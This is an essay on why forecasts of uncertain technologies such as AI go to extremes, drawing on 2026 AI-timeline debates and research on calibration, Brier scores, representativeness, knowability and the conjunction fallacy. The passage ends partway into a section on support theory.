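# Why forecasts of uncertain technologies go to extremes, and what keeps them in proportion

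## What makes a forecast extreme

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. For a mature technology, past performance keeps the estimates close together. For a new one, estimates often cluster at the extremes, where the technology will change everything or nothing, within a couple of years or never, for the best or for the worst. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the most disputed current case. An example from November 2026 is the question of whether AI systems will take over the work of improving AI in 2027 and speed it up so much that they soon outdo people at nearly everything. People who write about AI call this an intelligence explosion.

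On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The main evidence was a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

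Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026) disagreed in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. They don't show whether a system that excels at AI research would go on to master every other field. People who expect slow progress usually think this step needs outside inputs, such as data from those other fields. Naam challenges the forecasts on different grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work, he argues that the systems manage far shorter stretches of real research than the popular charts project, and that the gap is growing.

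The forecasts in these posts differ less than their titles, which contradict each other. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Someone who calls such AI "not likely" could also give it a 35% chance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. How extreme any of these forecasters are depends on what "extreme" means, and the word has three senses that are easy to confuse.

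### Probability, date and outcome

A forecast can be extreme because its probability is near 0 or 1. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) measure this as the distance from one half, so a probability near 0 is as extreme as one equally near 1. A former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar position from LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Taken at face value, both positions put the probability close to 0, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the species "might not be here".

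People with a reputation for alarm also make extreme forecasts on the low side. Three months before their November update, the AI Futures forecasters estimated how soon AI would speed up AI progress. Even their model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They now infer a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's report, so if METR is right, the unlikely speed-up happened. One such miss proves little, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25.

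A forecast can also be extreme about timing, if it names a very early or very late date and gives little chance to other dates. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives by the end of 2028. Another gives 10% by 2028, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. Only the first forecast is extreme. The second includes some dates that sound outlandish, but it spans six decades because the forecaster is uncertain. A journalist who quotes only its early end ("AGI could arrive by 2028") makes a cautious forecast sound bold.

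A forecast with a wide range of dates can still be extreme. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the Singularity, his name for the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, would come between 2005 and 2030. That range spans 25 years, but it is still a firm prediction that the Singularity will have come by 2031. If a forecast assigns probabilities to a range of dates, we can work out the chance that the event happens before a given deadline.

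The remaining sense concerns the outcome the forecast describes, its best or worst case. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That outcome is about as extreme as any could be, but the probability is moderate because it leaves real room for either result. Someone who says 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% has moved towards the middle of the scale, even if the new number frightens people more. Whether 10% justifies drastic action depends on the stakes, and two people who agree on the number can disagree about that.

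A single forecast may be extreme in some senses but not others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The date is very early and the outcome is terrible, but "reasonable chance" is vague and may well mean a modest probability.

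### Spread and drift

Spread is the range of opinion among forecasters at one moment, and drift is the steady movement of one person's or group's forecasts in one direction over time. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was more likely than not, while thezvi thought it was somewhat less likely than not. Both had the same report available. Lifland's forecasts also drifted. His median for that milestone (the date by which he saw an even chance of reaching it) moved from about 2030 to 2027.

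A forecast may drift because of new facts about the world, new opinions about what the milestone requires, or both. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. His median moved partly because the length of tasks AI could manage had been growing faster than he had assumed. After seeing a new model at work, he also cut the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would have to complete 80% of the time, from three years of a person's work to one.

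How far a field's forecasts have moved doesn't show how much its members disagree, or vice versa. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* looked at five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though many still disagreed about whether AGI before 2030 was plausible. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. As thezvi points out, "timelines" may refer to the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer matter, or everyone's death.

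### Calibration, resolution and base rates

Judging whether a forecast is too extreme requires a standard. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so 70% forecasts should come true 70% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that a person who gives every baseball team a 50% chance of winning will be well calibrated, but these forecasts won't help anyone predict a particular game. Collins calls such a person a fence sitter in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, his summary of a nearly 20-year study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political and economic forecasts on both qualities. At the other end, the ideal forecaster gives only probabilities of 0 or 1 and is always right. Good resolution therefore requires forecasts away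 from the middle, but calibration suffers when they are further from it than the evidence allows.

For dates and quantities, the corresponding fault is overprecision, which means being too certain of an estimate and so giving too narrow a range. If a forecaster gives a hundred ranges with 90% confidence in each, and only sixty contain the truth, the ranges were too narrow. Overprecision differs from optimism because an overprecise forecaster may err early or late.

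A common check on both problems is the base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens among comparable cases (the reference class). Just thinking of a reference class can make people's judgements less extreme. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans for the chance that Chicago would beat Detroit on 21 March. Fans who read about that game alone gave 72% on average, while fans who saw it listed among three meetings of the two teams gave 63%. Two other pairings showed the same pattern. This small demonstration measured only how extreme the answers were, not how accurate they were.

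Unlike basketball, an intelligence explosion has no obvious reference class. The computer scientist Narayanan uses software engineering as the precedent. He argues that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster and the gains for users remain unclear, so by default we should expect the same of AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, uses competitive programming and well-defined mathematics, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Each relies on only a handful of cases. They disagree mostly about which reference class to use, and there is no formula for choosing one.

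### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose an event has a true rate q and somebody forecasts f. With chance q the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − f)²; with chance 1 − q it does not, and the score is f². The expected score is

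q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no choice of f reduces it. The term (f − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls these the refinement loss and the calibration loss. The penalty is zero only when f equals q, so a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score only by stating it. *Calibeating* (2022) calls a score with this property "strictly proper".

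| Stated probability | Expected score if q = 0.7 | Expected score if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For an event with a true rate of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, where lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, as it does for any event. A forecast of 0.95 scores about 0.27, so a person who leans the right way with too much confidence does worse than one who doesn't lean either way. For this event, any forecast above 0.9 scores worse than a forecast of 0.5.

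When the true rate is 0.95, the ranking reverses. The extreme forecast of 0.95 is now the best, with a score of 0.0475, while the moderate forecast of 0.7 scores 0.11. Even a forecast of complete certainty does better than the moderate one, scoring 0.05. The Brier score doesn't favor moderate forecasts, since the penalty for saying 0.95 when the true rate is 0.7 is 0.0625, the same as for saying 0.7 when the true rate is 0.95.

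The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09, and a forecast of 0 has one of 0.10. The difference is tiny, though the two forecasts might lead to wholly different policies. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of 0 for something that then happens.

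Nobody observes q in practice, so scorers group forecasts by their stated probability and compare that probability with the share that came true. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows that the Brier score splits in the same way over such groups. If half of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% to all of them scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% to fifty of them and 10% to the rest, and is right about how often each kind comes true, scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference is resolution. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) states the general result that the expected score is best when forecasts are calibrated and also lie mostly near 0 and 1.

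This needs many questions, because a single outcome, such as whether an intelligence explosion happens in 2027, cannot show whether 35% or 65% was the better estimate.

### The rival explanations

Why, then, do forecasts of uncertain technologies gather at the extremes? Several explanations are on offer:

- People read too much into thin evidence, especially when their uncertainty feels like missing knowledge (epistemic) and not like chance (aleatory).
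- Vivid scenarios and strong feelings make the best and worst cases seem more probable than the duller ones in between.
- Groups, audiences and contests reward bold forecasts, whatever the forecaster privately believes.
- The outcomes may themselves be extreme. If AI that improves AI research sets off a runaway, a middling future is the improbable one; as Noahpinion sums up that dispute, it turns on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.
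- Forecasters move too little, so the real fault is timidity. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow, those of superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments) among the worst.

These explanations differ on whether extreme forecasts are mistakes. If thin evidence or vivid scenarios produce them, they should score badly, and moving them towards the middle should help. If the outcomes are extreme, the same correction makes forecasts worse, as it does in the table when q is 0.95. If forecasters are too timid, they should respond more strongly and sooner to new evidence, which may move them towards an extreme or away from one. The explanations also differ on remedies. Training might help a person who misjudges the evidence, but someone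 who exaggerates for an audience may already hold a more accurate view and would need a reason to state it.

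## The case that people read too much into thin evidence

Some forecasts may be extreme because people form an impression from whatever evidence they have, then make a prediction as extreme as that impression, without allowing for how unreliable the evidence is. If so, people should forecast new technologies especially badly, because the evidence about them is scarce and often unreliable.

### Predictions as extreme as the impression

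The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict whichever outcome most resembles the evidence, a habit they called representativeness. Predicting this way leaves out how common each outcome is and how often predictions from that kind of evidence come true.

In their best-known experiment, 114 graduate students in psychology read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather mechanical young man with little sympathy for other people. They ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% put computer science above the humanities and education, although a separate group had guessed that the humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The rankings almost perfectly matched a third group's rankings of how much Tom resembled the typical student in each field (a correlation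 of 0.97). Yet the students didn't trust the sketch, which came from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material. Their median guess was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

Even worthless evidence can make people ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of 100 men contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When participants knew nothing else about a man, they correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% or 70%. Then they read that Dick was 30, married, highly able and likeable, which fits both professions equally well. Both groups now said 50%. Neglecting the base rate made these answers less extreme, so neglect alone doesn't explain extreme forecasts, but it does produce them when the evidence is striking.

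The most telling case for predictions of quantities comes from the Israeli army. Experienced officers watched and tested candidates for several days, then predicted each successful candidate's final grade in officer training school. They knew of research showing that the correlation between their predictions and the results was only about 0.20 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Yet across more than 200 cases, the predicted grades were distributed almost exactly like the real ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

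That match was a mistake, because the officers' predictions should have varied as much as the grades only if the officers could foresee every grade. If they knew nothing, they should have predicted the average for everyone. With a validity of 0.20 to 0.40, their predictions should have varied only a fifth to two-fifths as much as the grades. They predicted top marks about as often as candidates earned them, but often for the wrong candidates.

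In another experiment, three groups predicted students' grade averages from the same set of percentile scores. The first group learned that the scores were the students' class standings in grades, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second group believed that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could do very differently after a bad night's sleep, yet their predictions were just as spread out as the first group's. The third group believed that the scores measured sense of humor, and their predictions were less extreme, though still too extreme. People seem to discount evidence that is about something else, but not evidence that measures the right thing badly. A staged demonstration of a new machine is clearly about the right thing, but it may still be a poor guide to how the machine will perform in ordinary use.

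Confidence doesn't help to sort good predictions from bad ones. Kahneman and Tversky found that people were surest when predicting outstanding success, and surer of utter failure than of a mediocre result, although the largest errors occur at the extremes. People were also more confident when the evidence was consistent, even if it was consistent only because it overlapped. They felt surer predicting grades from two highly correlated tests than from two uncorrelated ones, even though each test predicted grades equally well by itself and the uncorrelated pair therefore contained more information. Similarly, five enthusiastic articles about a technology provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same chart.

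### How far to pull an estimate back

Kahneman and Tversky state the correct rule in words: the less accurate a prediction is likely to be, the closer it should stay to what one would have expected without the specific evidence. The usual way to write this as a formula is

estimate = base + r × (impression − base).

The base is the average for comparable cases. The impression is the value that the evidence suggests at face value, and r is the validity of such impressions. The formula assumes that impressions vary about as much as outcomes do. Suppose that comparable technologies took 30 years to arrive, a forecaster's impression is that this one will take 5, and the evidence has a validity of 0.3. Then

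estimate = 30 + 0.3 × (5 − 30) = 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 years.

The evidence still lowers the estimate from 30, but by less than a third of the distance to 5. The same formula applies to sceptics. Someone whose impression is 60 years, on equally weak evidence, should say 39. The correction narrows the gap between the two forecasts from 55 years to 16.5.

Weak evidence should also narrow the range around the estimate very little. Under the standard assumptions (a straight-line relation with the same scatter throughout), the remaining spread is √(1 − r²) times the spread for comparable technologies. If the correlation r is 0.3, the range keeps 95% of its original width. Somebody who says "22.5 years, give or take two" has corrected the estimate but given far too narrow a range.

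| Validity (r) | Estimate if base is 30 years and impression is 5 | Remaining spread, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.5 years | 99% |
| 0.3 | 22.5 years | 95% |
| 0.6 | 15 years | 80% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 years | 44% |

The estimate depends heavily on r, and nobody knows r for a one-off technology. Calculating a correlation requires many pairs of impressions and outcomes. The army could compare hundreds of predicted grades with real ones, but a technology that arrives once supplies only one pair, and only after the forecast has stopped mattering. A forecaster could take r from the record of past technology forecasts, or from their own record on short-term questions. But choosing between records also takes judgement, and a person who finds the evidence compelling will be tempted to choose a high r. With r at 0.9, the estimate is 7.5 years, close to the excited forecaster's original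 figure.

The base is also uncertain because it depends on the choice of reference class. Some of the candidate technologies never arrived, so they have no number of years to include in an average. The formula still shows which way to move a forecast and requires people to state how much they trust their evidence, but it can't settle a dispute between people who trust the evidence to different degrees.

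The 1973 experiments don't show that every intuitive prediction is too extreme. Participants made only a few judgements each, mostly about imaginary students, and never learned how they had done. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledge that people often avoid the ends of a scale, which can make their predictions less extreme. For this reason they compared predictions with other judgements on the same scale, not just with outcomes. They found that people were no more cautious when predicting the future than when describing the evidence.

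### Strength and weight

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012; first published in 1992) developed the idea by separating the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is. Weight is how much trust the evidence deserves, such as how credible the letter's writer is. According to *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. If so, we would expect them to be overconfident when the evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot.

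Suppose a bent coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favored side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance that the coin favors heads. Ten heads in 17 tosses looks like much weaker evidence, but the difference is still three, so the chance is also 77%.

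Tversky reports that in experiments with random samples of this kind, people overestimated the probability when a small sample had a lopsided proportion and underestimated it when a large sample had a moderate one. He thought this could reconcile earlier experiments that had seemed to conflict, in which people updated too cautiously on large samples of moderate strength but scientists were too ready to expect striking results from small samples to replicate.

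The same pattern appeared when participants predicted behavior in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or compete. They were significantly overconfident when predicting the choices of somebody they had just met and slightly underconfident when predicting their own. A brief meeting can leave a vivid impression based on very little, while people have a lifetime of evidence about their own habits.

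A technology forecast often combines the two kinds of evidence. An astonishing first public demonstration is strong evidence of low weight. Figures on how long many earlier inventions took to spread may be moderate evidence of high weight. On Griffin and Tversky's account, forecasters will overrate the demonstration and underrate the figures. The account can also support bold forecasts. A long series of small, consistent improvements has considerable weight, and people who look for one decisive breakthrough may underrate it.

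### Uncertainty that feels like missing knowledge

People may also go to extremes because of the kind of question they think they are answering. Many questions involve both epistemic uncertainty, which is about facts we don't know, and aleatory uncertainty, which is about chance. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) illustrates the two with President Obama's 2011 decision to raid the compound where Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama didn't know whether bin Laden was there, and put the odds at 55 to 45. Whether the raid would succeed also depended on luck, such as whether equipment failed that night.

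The same small advantage justifies different probabilities depending on whether a question has a fixed answer or turns partly on chance. Fox and Ülkümen point out that someone confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should be nearly certain that France is larger, but someone equally confident that Norway's soccer team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match. A person who treats a question of chance as if it had a fixed answer would therefore be too sure.

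Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether people who see a question as more knowable give more extreme probabilities. Their preliminary check was the basketball demonstration, in which fans were less sure Chicago would win a game when they saw it listed among several between the same two teams. They think the list reminded fans that results vary from game to game. They then ran four larger studies.

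In the first study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 games in the opening round of a national tournament. The organizers rank the teams, so everyone had the same guide to their strength. The fans also rated how much the results depended on things a person could know and how much on chance. For each additional point on the seven-point knowability scale, probabilities averaged 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In the quarter of responses with the highest knowability ratings, 16% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, compared with none in the lowest quarter.

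The second study asked 205 people about 12 subjects, from geography to soccer. Comparing subjects is harder, because a set of questions may get extreme answers simply because one side is much stronger. The researchers therefore also asked participants to rate the strength of each side and used the model

odds = (strength of A / strength of B)^k.

Here k measures how sharply a person turns a difference in strength into a difference in probability. If one team is 25% stronger than the other and k is 1, the odds are 1.25 to 1, a 56% chance of winning. If k is 4, the odds are about 2.4 to 1, a 71% chance, even though the person's opinion of the teams is the same. Across the 12 subjects, k was higher where people thought the question was more knowable (a correlation of 0.88), and the model's estimate of k for the most knowable subject was 4.3 times its estimate for the least knowable. Answers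 averaged 36 percentage points from 50% on whether the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean, compared with 10 points on whether Italy's soccer team would beat Germany's.

These differences may be reasonable, since the size of an ocean is more knowable than the result of a match. The same difficulty applies to the third study, in which 199 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer, over the previous year or on one arbitrary day. They gave more extreme answers about the year (k was 2.17, against 1.53 for the day), as they should, because daily temperatures vary more than yearly averages.

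Only the fourth study changed people's frame of mind without changing the question. A hundred students first guessed repeatedly whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. The researchers told half of them to look for a pattern and the others that the order was random. All of them then gave probabilities for which of two cities would be hotter on the following 1 July. The pattern seekers' answers were 2.9 points further from 50% on average, and their k was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the others. This is the best evidence that a feeling of knowability alone makes people's answers more extreme, but the effect was small. The two groups' ratings of how knowable the weather was did not differ reliably, so it's unclear whether the exercise worked as the researchers intended.

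More extreme judgments were not clearly less accurate overall. In the three studies where Tannenbaum and colleagues could score the answers, higher ratings of knowability went with worse calibration but better resolution. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no reliable difference in Brier scores. A sense of knowability usually improved scores on easy questions, where people tend to be underconfident, and worsened them on hard ones.

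Nobody in these studies forecast a technology, so applying the results to AGI timelines is an inference. Whether AGI will arrive by 2030 can seem already settled by whether current methods are enough, which a clever person should be able to work out. It can also seem to depend on which of many possible courses history takes, given funding, wars, regulation and lucky discoveries. People who see it the first way should give more extreme probabilities on the same evidence, whether their answer is "almost certainly" or "almost certainly not". Because the question is hard, the studies suggest that their forecasts would also score worse. But if the answer does depend mostly on facts about current methods, and somebody has good evidence about those facts, a confident forecast is appropriate.

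### Weak signals and strong ones

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) measures how much people overrate weak evidence. Its model assumes that people often know which way a piece of news should move them, but not how far. Someone who hears that a candidate did well in a poll, for example, knows to raise their estimate of the candidate's chances. If they have no idea how informative the poll is, it is sensible to treat it as news of middling strength. People who do this with every piece of news will overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Those with a rough idea of the strength should still shade their guess towards the middle, and so make the same errors to a smaller degree.

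In the first experiment, 500 participants each saw one playing card from either a green deck, which had more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimate in the right direction. When at least 60% of a deck was of its main suit, people adjusted too little, as in most earlier experiments. Below 60%, a range that earlier experiments had hardly examined, they adjusted too much, and treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

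Treating one weak signal as twice as strong as it is causes only a tiny error. If 51% of the green deck is spades, drawing a spade should raise the chance of green from 50% to 51%. Doubling the signal's strength raises the chance to about 52%. Weak signals can produce an extreme forecast only if many of them point the same way. Suppose a long run of small news items justifies odds of 3 to 1, a 75% chance. A person who doubles the strength of every item squares the odds and ends up at 9 to 1, or 90%. Someone who follows a technology through daily headlines is in roughly this position if most of the headlines are favorable.

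The researchers checked whether the result depended on the artificial setting by asking 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances of winning at various points in a game. A basket is weak evidence of who will win early in a game and strong evidence late in one. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth, with the switch coming in the third.

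They also examined betting on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Nobody knows the correct probability in these markets, so the researchers tested whether changes in belief were matched, on average, by an equal drop in uncertainty, as they should be if beliefs are rational. For example, if a probability starts at 0.5 and settles at 0 or 1, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0, so the squared changes along the way should add up to 0.25 on average. A larger average total means that people changed their beliefs more than what they learned justified.

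In both kinds of market, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off. For the options, news had little bearing on where the index would be months later, but the implied probabilities still moved back and forth. In the last two weeks before a contract expired, the excess movement disappeared or reversed. The researchers couldn't observe the strength of the news directly, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in. That is reasonable for a stock index, but it makes this a less direct test than the one with cards.

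Forecasting a distant technology is like pricing an option early in its life, except that the outcome is even further away. If the pattern carries over, people forecasting what will exist in 20 years will react too much to this month's news. However, the market result is about beliefs that swing. It can explain why a forecast looks extreme at its peaks and troughs, but not why someone would keep saying "within three years" for a decade.

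The model also depends on people paying attention to the news, knowing its direction, and making an imperfect but unbiased guess at its strength. Augenblick and colleagues list cases where these conditions fail, such as when people ignore very weak information. For technology, the hardest question is whether a given piece of evidence is weak. One person may see a new AI system that speeds up programming as a faint hint about AGI, while another sees it as close to proof. Under the model, people will make too much of the system if the first person is right and too little of it if the second is.

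### Ranges that are too narrow

Thin evidence should also leave a forecaster with a wide range of possible answers, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2024) found in four experiments that people realize how little they know but still don't widen their ranges enough.

In experiments by Soll and colleagues, people spread probability over all the possible outcomes in some population. A good distribution must allow both for variation in the outcomes and for the forecaster's uncertainty about where they center and how widely they spread. People allowed for the variation fairly well, since their distributions were about as concentrated as the real populations. But they didn't know the real distributions, so theirs should have been wider. The participants were aware of this uncertainty, yet they failed to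 spread out their probabilities to allow for it.

Forecasters who ignore the uncertainty in their estimate of an average give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose that the time inventions of some type take to reach the market varies with a standard deviation of 10 years. A forecaster knows this, but their estimate of the average could also be off, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the forecaster's total uncertainty is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. If the forecaster counts only the variation among inventions, and both errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the answer 80% of the time will contain it only about 64% of the time.

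This fits what Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect about questions that feel knowable. People may work out what follows from their picture of the world and forget to allow for the chance that it's wrong. In a technology forecast, the picture might be a trend line, with a range based on how far past points fell from it. The larger uncertainty is often whether the trend will continue, or whether it measures the right thing, and a forecaster can admit both doubts in the text without widening the range. If Soll and colleagues are right, reminding such a forecaster to be humble won't achieve much. Forecasters need a way to turn doubt into a wider range of years, which training in setting ranges might teach.

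## The case that vivid scenarios and strong feelings displace the middle

Forecasters often picture the future as a story. In one familiar story, an AI company automates its own research and loses control of the result. In another, AI cures the major diseases and makes everyone rich. Futures in which AI helps in some fields and disappoints in others, for many unrelated reasons, have no such plot and are harder to picture. If people judge a future's probability partly by how easily they can picture it, they will overestimate the chances of triumph and disaster and underestimate the chances of the outcomes in between.

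### Why details persuade

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second forecast can't be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended in every future where both events happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 and called this error the conjunction fallacy.

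The forecasters also thought a 30% drop in American oil consumption less likely (0.22%) than the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). Among 245 students, the estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

In each pair, the extra detail supplies a cause, which seems to be the main reason people judge the more detailed version likelier. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.

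The Istanbul result has a more charitable reading. Forecasters who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, while the others had just been given a reason to worry. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group's may have been sensible. Neither event happened in 1983, but that hardly helps to choose between two probabilities below 1%. The experiment shows that a story raises the probability people give to its ending, but not that the higher figure is worse. The story also made an extreme outcome seem more likely by moving the forecasts away from zero, which made the stated probability less extreme.

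The fallacy also depends on wording. In one version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11% did. People can evidently recognize that a group can't be larger than one that contains it when the question makes this clear. Published scenarios seldom make it clear, because readers see the detailed story without the bare outcome to compare it with.

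### Multiplying the steps

Each detail in a forecast needs its own evidence. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a futurist describing an arms race and asks how he knows the other country will be China. Without that detail, the forecast would be less vivid but more likely to be right.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The scenario is therefore about twice as likely to fail as to come true, even though each step is likely.

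| Number of steps | Whole sequence, if each step has an 80% chance | Whole sequence, if each step has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The table also shows how the same method can mislead in the other direction. If each step really has a 95% chance, a cautious forecaster who puts them all at 80% will give a five-step sequence 33% when the right answer is 77%. With ten steps, the forecast will be 11% when the right answer is 60%. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's article listed six stages at which Trump might fail. Six stages at 50% each multiply to 1.6%. Even odds overall would have required about 89% at every stage, and few people would have dared to go that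 high each time.

People who have learned to fear overconfidence may be especially prone to this mistake. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who had read that people's 90% forecasts often come true less than 90% of the time might have refused to give probabilities that high.

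In a passage that jefftk (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says that the probability for a later stage should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. The main technical error is failing to make that assumption. Silver was probably still picturing the Trump he saw in August, but a Trump who had already won the delegates would have been a much stronger candidate. Forecasters also go wrong by treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

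Critics of the term "fallacy" are right that multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. A single nomination also doesn't prove that 2% was too low. The narrower, useful lesson is that small errors at every step add up, and they usually all point the same way.

Overestimates add up when a forecaster lists several routes to one outcome, any of which would be enough. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one leads there. If the true figure for each is 3%, the chance is only 26%. An alarmed forecaster can therefore make disaster look likely by listing every way it could happen, and a sceptic can make it look negligible by listing everything that must go wrong first, even if every number on both lists sounds reasonable.

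### Imagining many futures

A list can raise a probability even when nobody does any multiplying. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The theory's basic formula is

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where H is the outcome in question, A is the alternative, and s is the support that each seems to have in the evidence that comes to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of cases usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they would have overlooked.

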